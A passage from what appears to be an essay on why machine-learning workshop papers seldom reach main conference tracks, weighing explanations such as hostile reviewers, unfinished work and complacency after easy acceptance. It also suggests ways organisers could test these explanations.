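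These accounts come from a handful of people, and Krueger's conversations are stylised. They also concern researchers who may not have written a workshop paper either, in which case workshop status can't have held them back. Organisers could get better evidence by asking on the submission form whether authors have already sent the work to a main track and whether they intend to. A year later, the organisers could compare the answers with what the authors did.

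The evidence on whether workshop papers are unfinished is mixed. In Jagielski's experience, preliminary work is the most common kind of workshop paper, but the five papers traced from workshops to ICLR's main track were already under review there. Comparing the workshop and final versions of a larger sample would show how many papers still needed substantial experiments.

All three explanations can apply to the same paper. A researcher who expects hostile reviewers may not bother to submit, and without a deadline may never run the last experiments. A workshop could make this worse if easy acceptance leaves authors satisfied with a five-page paper. Organisers could check by comparing papers they narrowly accepted with papers they narrowly rejected. If acceptance makes authors complacent, the rejected papers should reach main tracks more often than the accepted ones.
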